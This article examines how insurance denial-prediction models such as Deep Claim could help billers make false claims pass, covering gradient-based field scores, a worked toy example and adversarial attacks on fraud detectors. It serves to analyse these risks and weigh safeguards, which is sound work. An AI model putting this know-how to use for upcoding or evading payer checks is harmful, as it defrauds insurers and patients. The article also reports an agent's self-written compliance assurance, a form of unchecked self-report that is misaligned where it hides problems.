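# Dual-use risk in insurance claims-review models: how they could guide fraudulent billing, and the safeguards proposed

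## How insurance claims are checked, and which models do the checking

Health insurers in the United States pay for most care based on a claim, a coded statement in which a provider (a doctor, hospital, laboratory or supplier) lists the patient's diagnosis, the care given and the charges. The payer is the insurer or public program that decides whether to pay the claim. Payers receive far more claims than their staff could read, so software settles most of them. Payers now also use predictive models to pick out claims to deny or investigate, and hospitals use them to estimate, before sending a claim, whether the payer will refuse it. The term "claims-review model" covers both uses.

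Such models are dual-use, meaning that the same output can serve honest or dishonest purposes. A warning that a claim lacks a supporting diagnosis helps a billing clerk add one that the doctor recorded but the clerk left off, but it also shows a dishonest biller which diagnosis to invent. The potential harm depends largely on what other checks the claim will go through and how often a person reviews claims.

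Much of the public detail about those checks comes from Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and younger people with long-term disabilities. It covers 68 million people and has more than 1.4 million providers, according to *Medicare Program Integrity and Efforts to Root Out Improper Payments* (2025), a brief from the health-policy research group KFF. Traditional Medicare, known as fee-for-service, pays providers claim by claim. Under Medicare Advantage, the program pays private insurers a monthly sum for each enrollee, and those insurers deal with the providers.

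### From visit to payment

A patient might see a doctor about chest pain and have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor's office then turns the medical record into codes. The diagnosis code comes from the International Classification of Diseases, in which R07.9 means chest pain of unspecified cause. The procedure code comes from the American Medical Association's code set, in which 93000 means a routine 12-lead ECG with a doctor's interpretation. Two-character modifiers can add details, such as which side of the body the doctor treated. The claim also identifies the patient and the provider and gives the date and the charge. It does not normally include the medical record, so the payer initially has nothing to check the provider's summary against.

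MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes what happens next. The office sends the claim electronically, often through a clearinghouse, a private firm that checks that the claim is complete and in the right format. All US payers use the same basic format. A fee-for-service Medicare claim goes to one of 16 Medicare administrative contractors, private companies that each process claims for a region or for medical equipment. In fiscal year 2023, these contractors handled more than 1.1 billion claims and paid about $431.5 billion.

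The contractor's software then applies edits, which are automated rules that approve, deny or set aside a claim before payment. The first group checks that the patient has Medicare coverage and that the basic fields are complete and plausible. A second group compares the claim with others already paid or pending to find duplicates, and checks for a prior-authorization number if the service needs one. An exact duplicate fails automatically, but a near match may be legitimate, for example when modifiers show that a surgeon did the same procedure on the left and right sides.

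The coding and coverage rules come next. Medicare has more than 4.5 million edits for combinations and quantities of codes, and updates them every quarter. If the office in the example billed separately for a heart rhythm strip, an edit would stop the charge, because a rhythm strip is already part of a 12-lead ECG. Medically unlikely edits catch improbable quantities, such as MedPAC's example of a claim for trimming 13 toenails. Coverage edits check whether Medicare considers the procedure reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis.

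A claim that meets every rule and needs no further investigation is "clean", and the contractor must pay it within 30 days or owe interest. A claim with missing or faulty information may be rejected, and the provider can then correct and resubmit it. A denied claim is one the contractor has processed and refused to pay, and the provider or patient can appeal through up to five levels. The decision comes with a remittance notice, which gives a standard reason code for each charge the payer has refused or reduced, for example because the charge duplicates another or the payer does not consider the service medically necessary. The notices are meant to help providers fix mistakes, but a dishonest biller can also study them.

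Denials are common. In 2024 the contractors initially denied 8 percent of Part A claims, which come from hospitals and other institutions, and 10 percent of Part B claims, which come mainly from doctors and outpatient services. They initially denied 14 percent of claims for medical equipment.

### Four controls, and what a person sees

Edits are the only control that every claim meets. Payers add three others: review before payment, review after payment, and investigation of suspected fraud.

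Before paying a claim, a Medicare contractor can hold it and ask the provider for medical records showing that the service was necessary. For some services, Medicare requires prior authorization, a decision on coverage before the patient receives the care. These services include procedures that are often cosmetic, some spinal surgery and many braces. MedPAC reports that payments for braces fell 85 percent between 2021 and 2024, but it is unclear from this decline alone how much of the missing billing was false and how much was for care that patients needed. Medicare also targets types of providers that concern it. Since September 2024, it has reviewed claims from newly enrolled hospices in six states before paying them. By June 2025, it had put 668 hospices through medical review and revoked the enrollment of 122.

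The traditional method is review after payment, nicknamed "pay and chase" because the payer finds the mistake later and tries to get the money back. Medicare's regional contractors do some of this work. Recovery audit contractors do more of it, on topics the agency specifies, and keep a share of the overpayments they recover. They identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal year 2024, a small sum compared with the hundreds of billions fee-for-service Medicare pays out each year.

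Private insurers refer suspected fraud to special investigation units, in-house teams that examine a provider's or patient's conduct across many claims. Five unified program integrity contractors do similar work for Medicare. Their investigators read medical records, visit premises and interview patients and providers, and they pass credible allegations of fraud to law enforcement.

People therefore review the claims that software could not settle, those selected for medical review, and the billing of providers already under suspicion. MedPAC says only a small number of claims get case-by-case manual review. If its codes fit together, the ECG claim would almost certainly be paid without anyone at the payer reading it.

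Recent rules on AI call for more human review of denials. In Medicare Advantage, a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue one, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). These rules protect patients from wrongful denials, but they don't cover claims that the software is ready to approve, which include every false claim that succeeds. Even the required reviews may be shallow. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that when an AI tool assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer.

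### Error, waste, abuse and fraud

A payer can lose money on a claim through error, waste, abuse or fraud. An error is an unintended mistake, such as a wrong digit in a code. Waste is spending on care that brings little benefit, such as a needlessly repeated test. Abuse is billing or treatment that departs from sound practice and causes the payer unnecessary expense, without proof of intent to deceive. Fraud is intentional deception or misrepresentation in what the provider submits. According to *Why did they do it that way?* (2025), a guide from NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, federal law provides civil, criminal and administrative penalties for fraud and abuse but does not address waste in the same way.

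"Improper payment" is an accounting term that can apply to any of these categories. It means a payment that the program should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including an underpayment. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, separately defines an "unknown" payment as one that an agency cannot classify because the documents are missing or inadequate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, counts payments with too little documentation as improper in its published estimates.

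CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the improper payment rate in fee-for-service Medicare at 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66 percent and $31.70 billion the year before. The estimate comes from a random audit. In 2025 reviewers thoroughly checked about 37,500 claims, chosen by chance, to see whether Medicare had paid them properly. The rate varied widely by type of provider. MedPAC gives 24.2 percent for suppliers of medical equipment and 3.2 percent for hospitals under the main inpatient payment system.

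CMS says the total "is not a measure of fraud", though news reports and politicians often quote it as if it were the cost of fraud. Insufficient or missing documentation accounted for 68 percent of the fee-for-service total, which can include cases where a doctor gave the care but lost the note.

The rate can also miss fraud, because reviewers judge a payment mainly by whether the records support it. A false claim backed by a convincing false record can count as proper. MedPAC mentions a Michigan oncologist who gave chemotherapy to Medicare patients who did not have cancer. The records for such treatment can look much the same whether or not the diagnosis is true. Since the official figure includes a great deal of money not lost to fraud and omits an unknown amount that was, fraud cannot be estimated by taking a fixed percentage of it.

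*Medicare*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that CMS's process for managing fraud risks in fee-for-service Medicare does not assess how likely those risks are or how much damage they could do.

### Two kinds of model, trained on different labels

A model that classifies claims learns from examples with known outcomes, called labels. These labels determine what the model can predict, regardless of how its vendor describes it.

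A denial-prediction model is usually a tool for the provider. It is trained on the provider's past claims, each labeled as paid or denied by the payer, often with the reason code. It estimates the probability that a new claim will be denied, and many such tools also point to the likely cause so that staff can address it before submission. KFF describes related systems used by insurers, which are trained on past claims outcomes and predict coverage decisions.

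Fraud-scoring models are mostly used by payers. They rank claims or providers by how suspicious they look, and investigators start at the top of the list. There are few proven frauds to train the models on, and the claims labeled honest may include undetected fraud.

Denied claims and fraudulent claims overlap very little. Most denials concern coverage, paperwork or coding, and some are plainly the payer's mistake. Medicare Advantage insurers partly or fully reversed nearly 82 percent of the prior-authorization denials appealed in 2023. Only a small share of denials were appealed, presumably the stronger cases, so this rate can't be applied to all denials. The reversals still make a past denial weak evidence that the care was inappropriate, and Mello and colleagues caution that models trained on past denials can entrench the insurer's errors by treating them as correct. Fraudulent claims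 that got through are labeled "paid", so a model trained on this history to predict denials learns what the payer accepts but cannot learn whether the care took place.

The two labels also differ greatly in how many examples are available. Medicare's contractors processed about 950 million Part B claims in fiscal year 2023, which would yield about 95 million denials at the 2024 denial rate. MedPAC reports that the inspector general's investigations led to 701 criminal and 876 civil actions over Medicare and Medicaid in fiscal year 2025. The gap is very large, even though the counts are not directly comparable because a single case may involve thousands of false claims.

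Confirmed cases are scarce because fraud requires intent, and proving intent takes a long investigation. Many disputes end earlier, with a repayment or settlement that leaves intent unresolved. Model builders can instead use a substitute label, such as the inspector general's list of providers barred from federal health programs, which grew by 2,839 people and organizations in fiscal year 2025. But the government also bars providers for patient abuse or for losing a license. A 2020 study by Nicholas and colleagues, which MedPAC summarizes, put providers excluded for fraud, patient harm or a revoked license into one group. A model trained on such a group would learn patterns from all three kinds of cases.

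Another approach uses no fraud labels and looks for billing that departs from the normal pattern. CMS's Center for Program Integrity runs Medicare's Fraud Prevention System, which dates from 2011 and searches claims data for aberrant billing. When its models find a suspicious pattern, the system generates a lead and ranks it by priority. CMS passes the leads to its contractors, who begin many of their investigations this way. The system also identifies new edits that can reject or deny similar claims before payment, and CMS has recently begun applying the system's edits earlier in processing. An unusual pattern is only a reason to investigate, because an honest doctor who is the only specialist in a rural region may bill unlike anyone else nearby. According to *CMS Takes on Medicare Fraud*, a commentary from the budget-policy group CRFB, CMS has since added a Fraud Defense Operations Center,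 which will also use AI to find improper payments.

### How widely insurers and hospitals use AI

The best figures for insurers come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. It covered 93 companies in 16 states, and 84 percent of those responding used AI or machine learning for some purpose, including uses far from claims review, such as disease management. Mello and colleagues report that 44 percent used AI in deciding claims, 37 percent in prior authorization and 56 percent in utilization management, the wider work of judging whether care is necessary. The survey is two years old and probably understates present use. It also didn't measure how much authority each tool has, since a company that uses AI only to sort incoming claims and one that lets it approve them would both count as users.

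In 2026, fee-for-service Medicare began a trial in parts of six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes and nerve-stimulator implants. The companies receive a percentage of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance.

There is much less evidence about hospitals. Mello and colleagues describe concrete evidence about the use of these tools as scarce, and they give no adoption rate for providers. KFF describes hospital tools for coding, billing and eligibility checks, along with "ambient scribes" that listen to a visit and draft the record. It adds that AI-written records can let providers maximize payment by assigning codes with higher rates. Most products Mello and colleagues found on the market serve either insurers or providers, but some newer vendors sell to both and offer a shared framework for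 making the decision.

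## How a model that predicts denials can help write false claims that pass

A denial-prediction model gives a hospital the same warning whether the hospital then makes a true or a false change to the claim. Deep Claim, a research system from 2020, is a useful example because its developers published how it works and acknowledged that someone could use it for fraud.

### Deep Claim, an early denial-prediction model

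In *Deep Claim*, Kim and colleagues (2020) built and tested a neural network with 2,905,026 de-identified claims from two US health systems. They worked at the company now called AKASA, which sells billing software to hospitals. The network's inputs come from the claim, not the medical record, and include the patient's age and sex, the insurer, the dates, the total charge, and the diagnosis and procedure codes.

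Deep Claim uses these inputs to predict the probability of denial, the likely reason codes and the number of days until the payer first responds. It also scores how much each field influenced the predicted denial, so staff can see which entries to recheck.

The software turns the claim into a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries, many of them counts of particular codes. Separate layers of a neural network process the diagnoses, the procedures and the remaining details. The network then multiplies the outputs of these layers, which helps it learn combinations, such as a procedure that a payer covers only for certain diagnoses. It compresses the result into a much shorter list, and separate output layers use that list to make the different predictions.

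In its developers' tests, Deep Claim scored 0.8045 for area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 0.7822 for a baseline neural network and 0.7813 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Precision is the share of flagged claims that the payer denied, and recall is the share of denied claims that the model flagged. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect model would score 1.

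That is a small improvement. AKASA's announcement, *Published Research*, reports a larger gain of about 22 percent over the best baseline. This is the relative gain in recall when the threshold is strict enough for 95 percent of flags to be correct. At that threshold, Deep Claim still caught only 47 percent of denials.

### The suspiciousness score

Kim and colleagues call each field's score its "suspiciousness score". It is the size of the gradient ∂p/∂x, the rate at which the predicted probability of denial, p, changes as the field's value, x, changes. The software can calculate this for every field in a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation it uses in training. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where it shows which pixels most affect the label.

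The name is a little misleading, because the score measures how much an entry influences the prediction, not whether the entry is wrong. A correct code for an expensive procedure may score highly just because the payer often refuses to cover it. A clerk looking for typing errors can still start with the highest-scoring fields, since a mistake there is the most likely to cause a denial.

A dishonest biller would start with the same fields. To get a false claim past a payer, the biller needs to know which change would lower the risk of denial the most, and the gradient estimates this. Attacks on image classifiers similarly use gradients to find small changes to a picture that will make the classifier mislabel it.

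The gradient is less exact for claims than for pictures because a diagnosis code is either on the claim or not, while a pixel can become slightly brighter. It can therefore only approximate the effect of swapping one code for another. The size of the gradient also doesn't show its direction. A user can avoid both problems by trying a new value and running the model again.

AKASA has patented a design that works this way. *Patents Assigned to AKASA, Inc*, a page on the legal-information site Justia, lists three patents for predicting how a payer will respond to a claim, issued in November 2021, January 2024 and February 2025. The user sees a score beside each field, changes a value and gets a new denial probability. The purpose is to correct data-entry errors. The design can also log changes and limit which fields the user may edit, but both features are optional.

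### An invented claim

A small invented model shows why the score cannot separate a correction from a lie. Suppose that a clinic is about to bill for a scan, and that the model looks at three possible problems. Let a equal 1 if the diagnosis code does not support the procedure, b equal 1 if the number of units is unusual, and c equal 1 if prior authorization is missing. Each is 0 if the problem is absent. The model calculates the log-odds of denial, z, as:

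z = −2 + 2a + 1.5b + c

The probability of denial is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The clinic's draft claim has a diagnosis that does not support it and no authorization, but a normal number of units, so a and c are 1 and b is 0.

| Version of the claim | Log-odds | Probability of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, with both problems | 1 | 0.73 |
| Authorization added | 0 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis code changed | −1 | 0.27 |
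| Both changed | −2 | 0.12 |

Changing the diagnosis helps more than adding the authorization, and the gradients rank them in the same order. In this kind of model, the gradient for a field is its weight multiplied by p(1 − p). For the draft claim, the gradients are 0.39 for the diagnosis, 0.29 for the units and 0.20 for the authorization. The units rank second even though there is nothing wrong with them, because the gradient measures how much a field could matter, not whether it has a problem. The patented design also allows multiplying each gradient by the field's current value, which reduces the score for the units to zero and leaves the diagnosis first.

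Suppose two clinics run this draft through the model. At one, the patient has a condition that justifies the scan, but the clerk picked the wrong code from a menu. At the other, the patient has no such condition, and the biller is looking for a code that will get the scan paid. Both clinics enter the same codes, so the model gives both a 0.73 probability of denial and puts the diagnosis at the top of the list. When they change the diagnosis to the same new code, the probability falls to 0.27 for both.

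The formula does not include the patient's real condition. A larger network or a longer history of claims would improve predictions of the payer's response, but would not add this information. To tell the two clinics apart, the software would need evidence from outside the claim, such as the doctor's notes, and those notes would have to be true.

### What developers have said about misuse

Kim and colleagues warned in one sentence that people could use such a system fraudulently, but they proposed no safeguards. AKASA omitted the warning from its announcement and called the prediction of reason codes and questionable fields "especially promising" because it could help hospitals improve claims before submission.

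AKASA's newer products use language models that read the whole clinical record of a hospital stay, according to the company's *Generative AI for the Healthcare Revenue Cycle*. The models suggest codes that staff may have missed and flag codes that the record does not support. Every suggestion must cite clinical evidence, and a person reviews it before the hospital sends the bill. AKASA says this leaves an audit trail.

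These safeguards supply some of what the invented model lacks, since a tool that has to cite the record should not recommend a diagnosis that appears nowhere in it. But AKASA presents them as protection against software errors and poor compliance, and does not discuss a customer who intends to deceive. The hospital writes the record and employs the reviewers, so a hospital intent on fraud could control both. The safeguards are more likely to stop a careless coder, or a single dishonest one whose colleagues are paying attention.

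In *Pattern Intelligence*, Lodhiya and McManus (2026) describe software developed by their employer, SlicedHealth, and already used by six hospital systems. The software groups claims that payers have denied or underpaid in similar ways, and a language model then describes each group in plain words, including the procedures and reason codes involved. These descriptions could help a hospital dispute a payer's repeated mistakes, but they also summarize what each payer refuses. The paper's section on limitations and ethics covers patient privacy, the lack of a correct answer to test against, and doubts about whether the results apply elsewhere, but it does not mention fraud.

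*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with something closer to a safeguard. The system is a group of AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. One tool recalculates the probability of denial after a hypothetical change to a claim. The developers limited it to two changes, obtaining prior authorization and shortening the processing time, so it cannot search for a more profitable diagnosis. In a test on 100 high-risk synthetic claims, it found a change that reversed the predicted denial for 63.

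Another tool in the same system weakens this limit because it lists the combinations of codes that payers deny most often. The sample report gives a 95 percent denial rate for claims that combine a knee prosthesis, a biologic drug and a diagnosis of migraine, and it recommends attaching a detailed narrative that links the three. The agents had no medical record, so they could not check whether such a link existed. An honest doctor who had a reason for the treatment could explain it in the narrative, but a dishonest biller could follow the same advice to invent a reason.

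The report ends its recommendations with an assurance that they are all compliant and involve no splitting of claims, no unbundling (billing separately for parts of one service) and no altered amounts or dates. The language model that wrote the advice also wrote this assurance. A separate compliance agent reviews each report for exposed patient details, claim numbers and insurers' names, but it does not check whether a claim is true. It removed all 280 identifiers that the draft reports exposed.

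### The argument in four premises

The case for treating these models as a fraud risk rests on four premises:

1. The model approximates the payer's decision.
2. It shows which fields matter most to that decision.
3. A provider can alter those fields without altering the care.
4. The payer will pay without checking whether the claim is true.

If all four hold, a dishonest provider can use the model to make a false claim more likely to pass, but each can be disputed.

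The approximation is often rough. At a strict threshold, Deep Claim caught only 47 percent of denials. If payers denied 10 percent of all claims, they would still deny about 5.6 percent of the claims that the model had not flagged. More recent approximations are no better. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested a random forest on 678,881 billed services from one US payer, which had denied 31.9 percent of them. The model reached a precision-recall area of 0.777. The paper did not test it on any other payer, so a biller could not assume that its predictions carry over.

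Expensive claims may be especially hard to predict. Lodhiya and McManus found that about a third to a half of high-dollar denials fit no recurring pattern, and changing their software's settings did not help. A provider would then get the least guidance on the most valuable claims. Payers also change their policies, which makes a model trained on old decisions less reliable.

A more fundamental limit is that a denial-prediction model is trained only on the payer's first decision, not on the results of later audits or fraud investigations. A biller who follows its advice may give hundreds of patients the same convenient diagnosis. This would lower each claim's predicted risk of denial, but a fraud-scoring model would rate the provider's overall billing as more unusual.

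The approximation can still be useful to a fraudster. Someone who sends thousands of small claims only needs to raise the average rate of payment, and can often correct a rejected claim and send it again. So the premise is most plausible for cheap, routine services that payers settle by fixed rules, and much less plausible for a single large hospital bill.

A field that strongly influences the model's prediction is not necessarily the reason the payer refuses a claim. In the sample report by Campos and colleagues, a claim without prior authorization had a 79.8 percent probability of denial, and the tool estimated that obtaining authorization would raise it to 94.3 percent. This may be because claims with an authorization request were denied more often in the synthetic data than claims without one, 39.4 percent against 25.9 percent. When the request was approved, the denial rate was much lower,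 at 15.4 percent. A user who trusted the estimate would therefore avoid requesting an approval that might well have helped.

The most effective change in that report was shortening the processing time, which cut the predicted probability of denial to 7.2 percent. But processing time is the number of days before the payer decides, which the provider only partly controls. A long wait may be a sign that the payer has already found a problem with the claim.

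Reason codes explain a denial more directly than field scores do, but they are harder to predict. Jadoon and colleagues' system flags services likely to be denied, then suggests reasons from a list of 67 codes. The correct code was among its first three suggestions for only 38.8 percent of all denied services. The suggestions could still save an honest clerk some time, and a dishonest biller could try each one in turn, but they do not reliably explain the payer's decision.

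It is also unclear how often following this advice changes a payer's decision. Jadoon and colleagues used only past claims. Campos and colleagues used synthetic claims, and the 63 reversals they report were changes in the model's prediction, not decisions by a payer. Lodhiya and McManus counted the money that hospitals might recover but did not track whether they recovered it. These studies therefore cannot show how much the tools help honest providers, let alone dishonest ones.

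Even a provider who knows which field to change may not be able to change it without being caught. The payer issues prior authorizations and can check the number on a claim against its own files. It also has the patient's age and other doctors' claims. A false diagnosis of a serious chronic illness may look strange if the patient never fills a prescription for it or sees another doctor about it. If the payer asks for the medical record, the provider needs a false record to match the false claim, which takes more work and creates more evidence of intent.

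The diagnosis on a routine claim is much easier to alter, because the provider chooses the code and usually sends no record with it. Software can also make the supporting record easier to write, although an ambient scribe's draft would at least start from what was said during the visit.

Changing a code to one that pays more is also often legitimate. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes part of the shift toward more serious diagnoses to new coding guidelines, and says that people must still validate what AI tools suggest. The association's hospitals have a financial interest in this view, but a more complete claim and an upcoded one can involve the same change of code.

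Finally, medical reviews and fraud investigations do check the truth of some claims. Even after a claim passes the first decision, the payer can take the money back years later. A provider who lied can face criminal charges, and prosecutors may use the false claims as evidence.

How much this deters fraud depends on how likely a check is and what it examines. MedPAC found that staff manually review only a small number of Medicare claims, which suggests that most routine claims face little risk before payment. A review of the paperwork may also miss a false statement that appears in both the claim and the supporting paperwork. The premise is too strong if it means that payers never check, but it holds for a large share of ordinary claims.

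This is also the premise a payer can do the most about. If payment depended on good evidence that the care took place and that the patient needed it, a model that perfectly predicted the payer's other rules could still be of little use for billing invented care. Making the predictions less accurate or detailed would instead make them less useful to honest providers, who rely on them to fix real mistakes.

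It is also unclear how much a model adds to what providers already know. Experienced billers can learn from remittance notices which claims are denied. With a model, a biller can learn similar things about many claims before submitting any, without producing denials that the payer might notice. This would matter most to a newcomer with no billing history, but a newcomer would also lack the past claims needed to train a model and would have to get one from a vendor. Vendors could therefore help limit misuse by deciding whom they serve and what they record.

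### An appeals tool turned against patients

Conversely, an insurer can use a predictor built for patients. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) released models that predict the outcome of external appeals, in which an independent third party reviews a health insurer's denial. The user enters a short description of the case and can add the type of insurance and the state. The model predicts whether the reviewer will overturn or uphold the denial, or indicates that the description has too little information for a prediction.

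Gartner drew on past cases from New York and California. The published summaries often reveal the result, so a model could score well by finding it there. To prevent this, Gartner marked the background facts by hand in 1,000 cases and trained a smaller model to extract them from 73,987 cases. The extracted text was meant to contain only what a patient could have known before appealing. On 9,745 cases held back for testing, one of the best models was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing that the denial would stand.

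Many patients do not appeal because they assume they will lose, and a forecast of success might change their minds. Regulators could use the same forecast to speed up review of denials that are probably mistakes. Gartner accepts that a wrong prediction could discourage someone from pursuing urgently needed care, and suggests that tools tell patients with urgent needs to ignore the prediction and seek expert help.

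Gartner warns that someone could turn the models into "semi-automated appeal reviewers" and use a low predicted chance of success as a reason to reject an appeal. An insurer could do this without changing the software. A patient who sees a 20 percent chance may still decide that an appeal is worth an afternoon's work, but if the insurer rejected every appeal below 50 percent, that patient would have no chance of success.

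The models are unfit to decide claims because they predict what reviewers usually decide, not what they should decide in a particular case. Reviewers can read the patient's chart and the insurance contract and ask for more information, but the models receive only a brief description. A patient with an unusual but valid reason for treatment could lose because earlier patients with similar descriptions lost. If the insurer later trained a new model on its own rejections, that model would learn to repeat them.

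Gartner's list of uses outside the intended scope includes fully automating denial reviews and appeals, and treating a predicted outcome as the appropriate one. But the models, data and code are public under a permissive license, so anyone can download them. Gartner has no practical way to see what an insurer does with its copy.

There is no public evidence that an insurer has used Gartner's models this way, but insurers have taken an interest in predicting appeals. In December 2022, employees of UnitedHealthcare, a large US insurer, met to discuss how AI could identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, so that the company could act on them earlier. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision at the start and avoid a later reversal. Patients would benefit if the company responded by approving care it would otherwise have wrongly denied. The same forecast could show an insurer which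 patients are unlikely to fight a denial, although the employees did not describe such a plan in their emails.

The meeting was about care after a hospital stay, such as in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealthcare denied 22.7 percent of prior-authorization requests for such care in 2022, compared with 7.6 percent of all requests. In a July letter to the company, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) wrote that the disparities its investigators found "either endure or have grown worse". The figures do not show how much of the gap, if any, is due to predictive software.

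## Where correcting a claim ends and fraud begins

A denial-prediction model responds the same way to a true change in a claim and a false one, so telling them apart requires comparing the claim with the patient's condition and the care provided. For example, a US doctor bills an office visit with a returning patient under one of five codes, 99211 to 99215, and the higher codes pay more. Since 2021, doctors have been able to choose the code based on either the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent.

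### Four acts

An honest correction makes a claim match the care given and the patient's condition. If the doctor's note supports level 4 and the clerk typed the code for level 3, changing the code to level 4 is an honest correction, even though it raises the payment.

Choosing the best-paid defensible code means picking the code that pays most, or that the payer is least likely to refuse, when several codes are accurate and the rules permit all of them. For example, a long conversation about a simple problem might qualify as level 3 based on the decisions the doctor made and level 4 based on its length, and the doctor may bill level 4.

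Upcoding is billing a code that pays more than the care or diagnosis supports. Billing that conversation at level 5 would be upcoding, because neither method of choosing the level would result in level 5.

Billing for care never given means claiming for a visit, test or item that the patient did not receive. The procedure code may fit the patient's diagnosis, so a reviewer who checks only whether the two match will find nothing wrong.

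None of these definitions includes intent, so they also cover mistakes, which are not fraud. A tired coder can upcode by accident, and a clinic can bill for a canceled visit because nobody took it off the schedule.

### Three hard cases

Software that reads hospital records often suggests a diagnosis that nobody wrote down. Suppose a blood test after an operation shows low hemoglobin, the software suggests anemia, and the surgeon agrees. The diagnosis is true, but the hospital may still not be allowed to bill for it. According to the coding specialist Cheryl Ericson in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis, one other than the main reason for the stay, if it required evaluation, treatment, diagnostic tests, a longer stay, or extra nursing or monitoring.

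Adding anemia to a claim is an honest correction if nurses repeated the test and gave the patient iron, but adding it to raise the payment is upcoding if the patient received only routine care, even if the patient was anemic. Ericson would not ask a surgeon to document anemia based only on routine daily blood counts.

An anesthesia claim can be false even when its procedure code is right, because payers usually pay for anesthesia partly by time. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) mention in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, that some physicians tend to exaggerate anesthesia times to increase revenue. Suppose the anesthesia lasted 100 minutes and the claim gives 115. The extra 15 minutes of care were never given, but the claim overstates a real service, so it fits better under upcoding than under billing for care never given, provided that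 the definition of upcoding covers quantities as well as codes. Rounding to the nearest five minutes doesn't increase a doctor's revenue on average, but always rounding up does, even though each claim looks ordinary by itself.

The third case is a code that a biller changes only because the payer denied the first one. The motive looks bad, but it does not determine whether the change is fraud. If the first code was a mistake, the new one may be an honest correction. If both codes are accurate, the biller is choosing between defensible options. If the first code was right and the new one is wrong, the change makes the claim false.

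The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny the combination. It recommended instead billing the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues, who report this example, place it in a gray zone because doctors add nothing false but leave out something true. The advice fits the definition of choosing a defensible code as long as the patient has each condition billed. Following it would be deceptive if a doctor left out a fact the payer had specifically asked for.

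### What a provider has to know

The False Claims Act is the main civil law against falsely billing the US government. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one. The falsehood must be material, meaning important enough to affect payment. A violator can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

A provider acts "knowingly" under the Act if it actually knows that the information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud, but ordinary carelessness is not enough.

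In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the supermarket and pharmacy company SuperValu, that whether a false claim is fraud depends on what the defendant believed when submitting it. A hospital whose coders thought a code was wrong cannot avoid liability by later finding a reasonable-sounding interpretation of the rule.

The Act has no separate test for software, so if a program suggests the code, a court would still ask what the people who submitted the claim knew. A coder who accepts a suggestion after seeing that the chart contradicts it has actual knowledge. A manager who stops the audits when they begin to reveal unsupported codes looks deliberately ignorant.

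Recklessness is harder to judge. A hospital that accepts thousands of suggestions without reading each one may be acting reasonably if it tested the software well and keeps checking samples. The same practice looks much worse once a diagnosis becomes several times more common and the hospital knows of no change in its patients. If the software makes a mistake despite reasonable checks, the hospital did not knowingly submit a false claim. It must still return a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, and knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the Act.

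A software vendor could also be liable for causing false claims if it knew that its product was generating them. Promising higher revenue does not prove that it knew. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 commentary on ambient scribes, quotes a company whose funding announcement said that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". A product could do that by finding accurate codes that staff had missed.

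The Act protects federal money, so it generally does not cover a claim paid by a private employer's health plan. A separate criminal law on health care fraud protects private insurers, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully.

### Everyday billing as a precursor of adversarial attack

An adversarial attack is an input deliberately crafted to make a model give the wrong output. Researchers first described such inputs formally in 2004, when they studied how spammers got past email filters. Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical billing already involves a less technical version of this practice.

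The argument starts from payers' use of automated fraud detectors, increasingly based on machine learning. Providers influence these systems by choosing how to describe a visit, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, so the financial motive and the habit already exist. Adversarial methods could automate the search for combinations of codes that pay the most or are least likely to be denied, and billing teams could then upcode on a larger scale without triggering the detectors.

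The article based its forecast on incentives and reported no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Part of the forecast came true a year later, when Deep Claim gave hospitals a way to predict whether a claim would be denied, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used such a tool to attack a fraud detector.

Finlayson, the lead author, defended the comparison with adversarial attacks in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). Finlayson conceded that providers mostly found profitable combinations by accident or by guessing and checking, which made the attack technically "fairly boring". But many researchers had come to define an adversarial example by the purpose of the person who supplies it, and by that definition a simple method still counts. Finlayson also knew of providers who were investing heavily in software to optimize their billing.

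The broad definition also covers honest people. A doctor who picks the more acceptable of two true codes is shaping an input to get a desired output, so the label "adversarial" does not distinguish fraud from the legitimate choice of a defensible code. Finlayson and colleagues recognize that motives can be good, and imagine a doctor who words a record so that an algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs.

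Upcoding also differs from the classic attack on an image classifier, in which the picture still shows a harmless mole and a person can see that the model has misclassified it. When a provider upcodes, the false statement is in the claim itself, so the model may read the claim correctly and still reach the wrong result, and a human reader would be fooled too. Training the model to resist small changes in its input would not reveal whether the patient was ill. The comparison is therefore persuasive about motives, but it is a useful guide to defenses mainly when the payer's data can show that a claim is false.

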